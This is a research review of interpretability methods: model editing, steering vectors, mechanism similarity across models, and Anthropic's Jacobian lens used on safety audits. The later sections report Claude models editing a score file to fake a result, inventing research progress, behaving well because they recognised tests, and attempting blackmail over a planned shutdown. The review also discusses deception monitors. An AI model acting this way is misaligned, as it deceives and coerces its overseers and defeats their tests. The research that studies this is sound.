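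Each of the five heads can affect truthfulness, but they can't all be the only place where the model encodes it. A trained edit may also create a new way of producing a behaviour, and if it does, its success is weak evidence of what the component did before. Under Pearl's hierarchy, as Joshi and colleagues apply it, the edit is evidence about an intervention but doesn't identify a unique mechanism. These results come from one model and one behaviour, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't prove localisation.

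### Editing the lookup stage

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the doubts about causal tracing but argued that better knowledge of the mechanism still helps. Tracing measures only how a component affects the final answer. Earlier research had divided the recall of facts into two stages. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name, then later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Editing the extraction stage could change the answer but leave the fact in the network, so a different question might still bring it out.

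The researchers searched for the lookup stage in two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta. They trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those of similar-sized edits at other locations.

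All the edits used the same kind of sentence, but the researchers also tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport far more often than the other models did. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models with edits chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers of the models with edits chosen by causal tracing, with accuracy peaking near 100%.

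This is better evidence about a mechanism than a changed answer alone, because the researchers predicted changes inside the network and in its answers to questions they had not trained on. But the retraining test was informative on only one task. On the others, the models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all, regardless of where the edit was made. The researchers also had to find the lookup layers separately in each model. Most research on editing concerns facts of this kind, so it is an open question, according to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), whether the same patterns apply to other things that models learn.

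### Steering vectors

Steering leaves the weights alone. To make a steering vector, researchers run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences. In the version that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) study in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, each pair consists of the same question with two different answers:

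v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

Here a₊ is the activation vector for the answer that shows the trait, and a₋ is the one for the answer that doesn't. At inference, the researchers add λv to the model's activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength. Preventative steering adds the same kind of vector during training instead.

Suppose the trait is formality and the layer holds only two numbers. Two formal answers give activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2). Two casual answers to the same questions give (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives the steering vector, (2, 1). With λ = 0.5, it changes an activation of (1, 3) to (2, 3.5).

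If the later layers use the first number as the degree of formality, adding the vector makes the answer more formal. The vector also raises the second number by 0.5, perhaps because the formal answers in the examples were longer. On some prompts, the later layers might instead use the first number minus three times the second. The vector would then change the result by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, making the answer less formal.

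Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) made a vector by subtracting activations for "hate" from activations for "love", and made other vectors for different topics and languages. On average, steering worked at only 20% to 40% of the layers.

### Steering that reverses

Tan and colleagues tested how reliable such vectors are on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how much the model favoured the answer that showed the trait. The slope measures how well the vector works. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

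The slopes varied widely from question to question in every set, and in several sets almost half were negative. An average can hide this. For example, a vector with a slope of 2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40% has an average slope of 0.8, which looks like a success.

Part of the variation came from the format. A vector might work better when the answer with the trait was labelled "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. But in many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for further causes in the models' activation patterns.

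The researchers also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait to the prompts. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is inconvenient because developers often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

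These tests used only multiple-choice questions, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. They are good evidence that an average effect doesn't guarantee the same effect on a particular input, but the share of reversals could be quite different in free-form text or in larger models.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Steering also has to compete with easier ways of changing a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts, reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, which supply steering directions from a learned dictionary of features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this result. It used a supervised procedure to select and label the dictionary's features, which raised performance close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. Part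 of the poor result therefore came from the choice of features, not from the dictionary itself.

A prompt is simpler still, and in Guide Labs' first test of Steerling it gave better overall results than steering.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses steering vectors for different languages to improve performance on tasks in those languages. On mathematics problems, steering with a problem's own language gave an average score of 65.87, compared with 62.43 for a random vector of the same length and 62.10 for the vector of the least similar language. The researchers chose the best settings for each vector, which can raise the score even for a random vector. The 3.4-point gain over the random vector is therefore better evidence that the direction matters than a gain over no steering would be.

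Language vectors also carried over between tasks. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.64 on mathematics problems without steering, 76.53 when steered with vectors made from such problems, and 77.04 when steered with vectors made from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Steering can also have side effects. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding a language vector at every token makes a model worse at predicting text in other languages. The effect was smaller when the vector was added only at tokens where features specific to the target language were active.

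### After further training

Companies often keep training a model after they have corrected it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested how this affects edited facts in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. Fine-tuning on unrelated data damaged some of the edits, and full fine-tuning damaged many more than LoRA did. For several methods, models with more edits lost a larger proportion of them. Occasionally, a failed edit began to work after fine-tuning.

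One method, AlphaEdit, places its changes in directions that a model's existing knowledge barely uses, so that they don't disturb other facts. The study suggests that this isolation makes the edits fragile, because little else depends on those directions and fine-tuning can overwrite them without increasing the error on the fine-tuning data.

Further training can change how a model's later layers use a steering vector's direction, much as it can make an old probe unreliable. The vector itself doesn't change, because developers store it separately from the model.

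The best layer for an intervention may also shift. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in three models, each before and after training to follow instructions. The overall pattern was similar before and after, but in Qwen3 the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14. Hase and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the best layer for editing also moved, but a team that used tracing to choose the layer would have had to repeat the tracing.

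### In another model

A weight edit is a matrix calculated for one layer of one model. A model with layers of a different size can't use it, and in a separately trained model of the same size, the same subject would probably have a different key. Researchers normally reuse the procedure instead. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, an architecture that isn't a transformer, but calculated new keys and values and tested which of its matrices to edit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used MEMIT on layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and layers 5 to 10 of LLaMA. For LLaMA, it also changed how heavily the method weights existing facts.

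Tan and colleagues found that traits that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They made a separate vector for each model, so the correlation helps predict which traits will respond to steering in a new model, but not whether a vector made for one model will work in another.

Copying a vector directly from one model to another could fail even if both models represented the same trait in equivalent ways. Suppose the first model stores information as (x, y) and the second stores the same information as (y, −x). The first model's formality vector, (2, 1), then corresponds to (1, −2) in the second. Those two directions are at right angles, so adding (2, 1) to the second model would not change its formality.

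Researchers can correct for this by fitting a map between the models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits this map using the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens, which can be paired by token when the models share a vocabulary. The paper uses the map to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, and between GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals, because the two models' token vectors had a similar geometry.

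Other results on transferring steering vectors between models are more mixed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that transferred vectors could make a model answer in some languages but not others, and worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites earlier work in which vectors transferred between models of the same architectural family.

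The Llama 3 result is the most useful for the safety team because a vector from a small model worked in a larger one. But the team could fit a map only after training the successor. The map might save the team from making a new vector, though they would still have to test the old one in the successor, including on individual inputs where its effect might reverse.

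## Do separately trained models learn the same mechanisms?

If ordinary training produced the same mechanisms every time, the safety team's findings would carry over to successor models without anyone having to design the mechanisms. The need for design therefore depends on how similar separately trained models already are.

It isn't obvious what would count as the same mechanism in two models, especially since the numbering of attention heads is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms could correspond:

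- Function: the components do the same job in both models.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for example, works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

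Trott considers a shared function the only strict requirement for two mechanisms to count as the same, and treats other similarities as further evidence. But different findings depend on different kinds of similarity. A monitor that reads layer 12 works on another model only if the mechanism is in the same layer, and a steering vector copied unchanged works only if the mechanism has the same configuration.

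### When and where a simple head appears

Trott tested development and position on Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. He looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one, a simple operation that should help any model that predicts text. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

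A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. If those shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence, the head scores 0.8.

In all four sizes, high scores first appeared at around 1,000 training steps, when the models had been trained on about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The shared timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

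The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to form in the middle layers.

Trott measured where the heads attend, but not what the models do with the information. Two heads could both attend to the previous token but copy different things from it. The result therefore covers the heads' development and position, but doesn't show whether they serve the same function.

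He concludes that the field should map the design properties of language models to the mechanisms that emerge in them. The effect of model size on timing is a small example. He also considers the objection that automated tools may soon find circuits so quickly that nobody will need to generalise from one model to another, but replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe what the models have in common.

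### Training the same network 50 times

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared every head in a network instead of one kind. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They trained the largest, which had 124 million weights, five times. Because heads are numbered arbitrarily, they matched each head in one network with the head in the same layer of another network that had the most similar attention pattern on a set of 100 prompts. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two patterns.

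In one eight-layer model, attention heads in the first layer had nearly exact counterparts in other training runs, with an average similarity of about 1.0, compared with about 0.70 in the fifth layer. The middle layers were usually the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

A similarity of 0.70 may indicate less agreement than it seems to, because attention shares are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose the second token in a two-token prompt gives 90% of its attention to the first token under one head and 10% under another. The two heads do nearly opposite things, but the cosine similarity between their patterns is 0.65. The first token's fixed attention to itself matters less in longer prompts, which may partly explain why similarity fell as prompts got longer.

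When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads had their closest counterpart at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers more often had theirs in a neighbouring layer. A head's approximate depth therefore seems fairly predictable if the architecture stays the same.

The residual stream was more stable across networks than the heads that write to it. This is possible because the stream contains the sum of the heads' contributions. If two heads add 2 and 3 in one network and 4 and 1 in another, the total is 5 in both. A monitor that reads the stream may be more likely to work on another network than one that reads a single head, though it would still have to account for differences in the directions each network uses.

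The choice of optimiser also made a difference. Half of the comparison used Adam, a common optimiser, and the other half used AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made the heads more similar across seeds in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP layers, while barely changing how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that AdamW helps by limiting the growth of weights, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This is the kind of link between design and mechanism that Trott asks for, but many developers already have this benefit because AdamW is common in language-model training.

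### Two ways to add on a clock

Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms for modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza, which are easiest to compare on a 12-hour clock. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that direction, so 1 scores cos 0° = 1 and 2 scores cos 30° = 0.87.

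The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. With the circle's centre at (0, 0), the number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07). This point is 0.26 from the centre, at an angle of 15°. The network then doubles the angle to 30° and also gets 1. Because it multiplies the scores by the distance from the centre, answer 1 scores only 0.26 and answer 2 scores 0.22.

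The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 6 + 7 also makes 1, but its midpoint is at 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°.

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last sum shows the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although their sum is 4. A network cannot distinguish the two sums from the midpoint alone.

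Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. A finding about which sums fail in a damaged Pizza network would not hold in a Clock network, even though both answer every sum correctly when intact.

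### How the recipe affected the algorithm

To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention. If M is the learned attention pattern and J is a pattern of all ones, the network used:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Networks mostly looked like Pizzas when α was near 0 and like Clocks when it was near 1. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it was at higher α in wider networks. Someone who knew the width and α could therefore often predict the algorithm before training.

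This works only for networks that place the numbers on circles. Among one-layer transformers, 34% did so, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and some of these also answered every validation sum correctly. The researchers defined a circle strictly, so a few of the other networks may have only narrowly failed to qualify, but most of the algorithms in deeper networks remain unexplained.

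Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, also hypothesize more broadly that all of these networks approximate the same map from a torus to a circle but break it into different intermediate steps. Two angles, u and v, specify a point on the torus, and their sum, u + v, a point on the circle. This shared map would make the networks alike, but it is little more than the task stated geometrically. Knowing it would not let us predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong.

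*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives a more specific shared description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The sum 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. Among the numbers 0 to 11, only 1 has both remainders, so together they identify the answer. In the networks, neurons with the same spacing respond to groups of answers that lie close together on their circle. Each spacing rules out some wrong answers, and several spacings together leave only the correct one.

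This account predicts that the number of spacings a network needs grows with the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 100 values to 10,000 would only double it. The researchers confirmed logarithmic growth in Clock, Pizza and MLP networks over a wide range of sizes, but only in networks with learned embeddings or more than one layer. This is a rare example of a claim about mechanisms that extends to larger networks, although it doesn't predict which spacings a given network will use.

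Two networks that share a mechanism when it is described broadly may not share it when it is described in more detail. For example, two Pizza networks could both double the angle but do so in different ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by listing the MLP layer's outputs for every input, and sets out to explain how the layer does the doubling. Researchers can also disagree about networks trained in the same way. One group proposed an algorithm for networks trained to combine permutations, and a later group rejected it after studying models trained under the same conditions. Some reported differences between mechanisms may therefore come from how researchers analyzed the networks.

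### Comparing whole layers in large models

Large models are too complicated to classify like this, so researchers often compare entire layers. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run two models on the same inputs and record one layer of each in tables X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every number in the layer. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate:

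CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when no linear relationship connects them.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, applied this to models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparison used 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, and they checked some results on two models with about 70 billion. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. Pairs of models had an average score of 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other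 models, while findings about later reasoning probably won't.

The high score is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than it seems, because models with random weights had an average similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models over the same questions. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the transformer architecture rather than from training. Pairs of models were also more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

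The low score of 0.274 after the decision point is also uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers in another comparison. The sharp boundary needs replication before a safety team uses it to decide which findings to trust.

Even a reliable CKA score would not show whether two models share a mechanism. Suppose two models each store a large quantity with a standard deviation of 10 and a small one with a standard deviation of 1. If they share the large quantity but their small ones are unrelated, their CKA is 0.9999. If the small quantity in one model is a sign of deception, the high score is no reason to expect that sign in the other.

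CKA can also be low for two models that work the same way. Suppose both store the same two independent quantities, but one makes the first ten times larger than the second, and the other does the reverse. Their CKA is only 0.02, even though later layers could undo the scaling and compute exactly the same thing. CKA also ignores rotation, so a perfect score doesn't mean a steering vector from one model will work unchanged in another.

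Usama and Chang also looked for information that models share and use. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answers were right averaged 66% accuracy on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the probe's directions from the models' activations, only 5.5% of answers to questions that most models got right changed on average. Both results suggest that the models share little of the information that determines whether they answer correctly, at least in a form that a linear probe can find.

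They also found a difference between two types of attention. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share them. The researchers removed heads one at a time and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Removing the most influential head changed 13 to 19 answers in the four models listed as multi-head, but only 6 in the two grouped-query models. If this holds generally, findings about single heads may not carry over when a company changes its type of attention. But the comparison covers only six models, and two of those listed as multi-head are Qwen models that appear to use grouped-query attention.

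### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

A more direct test is to use a circuit from one model to find a circuit in another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a score for how much each attention head and MLP layer matters to a task in a small model. The Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights has 528 such components, and the one with 3 billion has 700. A learned matrix converts the 528 scores into 700, and each new score becomes a gate between 0 and 1.

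The researchers then give the larger model a prompt in which they have altered the crucial information. In each component, they mix in the activation from the original prompt:

m · (original activation) + (1 − m) · (altered activation)

They train the matrix so that the larger model gives its original answer with the gates as nearly closed as possible. The components with the highest gates form the transferred circuit. They score the circuit by keeping different numbers of components and averaging how much of the larger model's performance returns.

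The method worked well for transferring circuits from the 1-billion-weight Llama to the 3-billion-weight one. On tasks not used to train the matrix, transferred circuits scored an average of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. Matching layers by relative depth alone did no better than random, so knowing a component's depth in the small model was not enough to find its counterpart in the larger one.

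Shuffling the small model's scores usually made the result worse. On subtraction, the result fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so the transfer depended on information about the small model's circuit. On easy science questions, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, which suggests that the matrix had mostly learned which components of the larger model are useful in general.

Other pairs of models did worse. The table gives the best transfer result for multiple-choice questions. Shao and colleagues report the transferred score as a percentage of the direct one, but a random circuit already gets about 0.25. The last column therefore compares only the gains over random:

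| Source and target | Transferred circuit | Direct circuit | Share of the gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The only clear success came where the direct search did worst, so the transferred circuit had less to match. In the Qwen models, hardly any of the gain carried over, even between models of fairly similar size. These models may still share mechanisms, because the method compares whole heads and MLP layers and could miss a mechanism that the larger model divides up differently.

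The matrix can be trained only after the larger model exists, as with the bridges between sparse and dense models and the maps for steering vectors. The method can therefore speed up a search for circuits in the larger model, but it can't predict them before that model exists.

### Different circuits within one model

Comparisons between models usually assume that each model has one mechanism for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption within individual models in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They did not compare separately trained models, but their results affect how to interpret any such comparison.

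They wrote several variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks about one of the boxes. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They then checked whether it also worked on another variant in the same model. Across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tested 136 pairs of variants:

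| Task | Circuits worked both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Most failures were one-way, which could mean that one variant's circuit contains everything the other needs plus something extra, or that the two circuits are different mechanisms that overlap. Rai and colleagues counted any drop larger than their measurement noise as a failure, so some of the 86 may be minor. About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task. The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

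A standard search can hide such differences, because a single circuit can have high faithfulness on two tasks even when the model uses a different mechanism for each. When the researchers mixed addition problems with box problems, the search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found using only box problems scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% were also in the addition circuit but not the box circuit, and 55% were in the box circuit but not the addition circuit.

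Different prompts can produce different circuits even in the same model, which complicates comparisons across models. Circuits for two prompt variants in the same model typically shared only about half of their connections. If two teams studied an old model and its successor using different prompts, a similar overlap would not show that the mechanism had changed. To show that, they would need to use the same prompts and first measure how much circuits vary within each model.

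### What ordinary training already makes predictable

The mechanisms found most consistently across models are simple operations on tokens. Trott points out that induction heads appear in models of many sizes, form at similar stages of training, work with the same kind of partner head and tend to sit at similar relative depths. He suggests this is because they work directly on sequences of tokens and help predict the next one. Consistent with this, continuing a repeated sequence, the standard task for studying induction heads, is the only one of the four tasks on which every circuit worked in both directions, though there were only nine pairs.

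Some of the more complicated mechanisms may also recur. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar algorithms appeared at different model sizes and stages of training, although the components that carried them out varied. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. The list-length failure that sparse and dense code models share is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the models behave alike.

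Usama and Chang suggest that mechanisms are more likely to converge when a task has few correct solutions. On mathematics problems, the models were more similar on questions that most of them got right (0.89) than on ones that most got wrong (0.76). The other three kinds of question showed the opposite pattern, though only slightly for common sense. Usama and Chang proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit modular addition well. Few tasks have a more tightly defined answer, yet the networks varied in the number of circles, their spacing and whether they used circles at all.

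Ordinary training therefore seems to make it fairly predictable that models will learn some functions, and when, but not which exact components or directions a monitor might read. Deception is probably harder to predict than copying a token, because a model could represent and carry it out in many ways. A design meant to keep a deception monitor working across separately trained models would have to create most of the correspondence between their mechanisms.

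The evidence is weakest for large models, which matter most. The studies with many seeds used models with at most 410 million weights and compared attention patterns, not what the heads do. The studies of larger models compared systems that also differed in size, and often in data and architecture, so they can't show which design choice caused a difference. Researchers could learn more by training a model with billions of weights from several seeds and tracing the same circuit in each resulting model, using the same prompts. They could then apply an intervention developed on one of these models to the others and count how often it works.

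## What frontier developers build

A design can make a future system more predictable only if that system's developers use it. Frontier developers' publications suggest that they choose architectures mainly for efficiency and performance, and study a model's mechanisms after training it.

### Architectures in use

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, publishes detailed accounts of its architectures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts transformer that keeps its predecessor's experts with minor adjustments, but changes the attention layers, the optimiser and the connections that carry each layer's output forward. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that uses about 1% of its 748 billion weights for each token of the prompt and about 2% for each token it writes. Using fewer weights per token saves computing power, but it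 isn't weight sparsity.

Other open models use recurrent layers in place of most attention layers. Recurrent layers keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) discusses two such models, Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Both have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. A recurrent layer has no ordinary attention pattern, so researchers could not look for induction heads there in the usual way.

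Closed developers disclose less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude models as transformers with attention and MLP layers, but it gives each layer's position as a percentage of network depth, which doesn't reveal how many layers there are. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company had adopted a particular interpretable design.

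None of these documents describes a frontier model that its developers trained to have readable mechanisms. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, since a closed developer might not announce one. OpenAI's sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones, and OpenAI describes them as much smaller than frontier models. It hopes that more efficient ways of training for interpretability "might be easier to put in production". Guide Labs has released a model with a concept layer, but at 8 billion weights it is also much smaller than frontier models.

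Research on mechanisms has influenced some architectures in another way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving H3 and BASED, two alternatives to the standard transformer. Those improvements made the models more capable, but not necessarily easier to interpret.

### Reading finished models

Anthropic's existing alignment tests failed on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company ran them before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers partly repaired the tests by subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, which raised the rate to roughly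 8%.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a more general tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in h(ℓ, t) would change h(final, t′). Averaging over 1,000 texts removes most of what is specific to any one text. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

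For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. When they removed its most active contents, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed the J-space, and it emerged during training.

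The researchers applied the lens to several cases from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. The edit was visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence about intent.

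The lens was more informative in a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. An auditor gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. That would explain the omission, which could otherwise look like an attempt to protect the company, but it would not explain the invented progress.

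They also returned to evaluation awareness. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

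In these cases, internal analysis changed what researchers believed about a model. In its summary of the work, Anthropic doesn't mention any resulting change to a model's training or release.

Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to design a new training method, which they tested on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections based on Anthropic's principles. On tasks where nobody asked it to reflect, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honest" also became more prominent in the lens, but this is weak evidence by itself because the training had taught the model to say such words.

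Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection provided better evidence. It raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's score unchanged. On a second benchmark, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing similar directions raised it only to 0.23. The researchers had some control over a mechanism's content because they chose which concepts to encourage, but training determined how the model used those concepts.

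### The same lens in another company's model

Ordinary training may produce the J-space in many models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that neither Claude's initial architecture nor its training explicitly promotes this structure. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports that he replicated the core claims on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

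Nanda is less sure that the details carry over. In Claude's middle layers, swapping an intermediate concept such as "France" changed the final answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself, "Paris". This suggests that the model works out the country first, then uses it to find the capital. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, both swaps worked about equally well, so those prompts are weaker evidence of separate steps.

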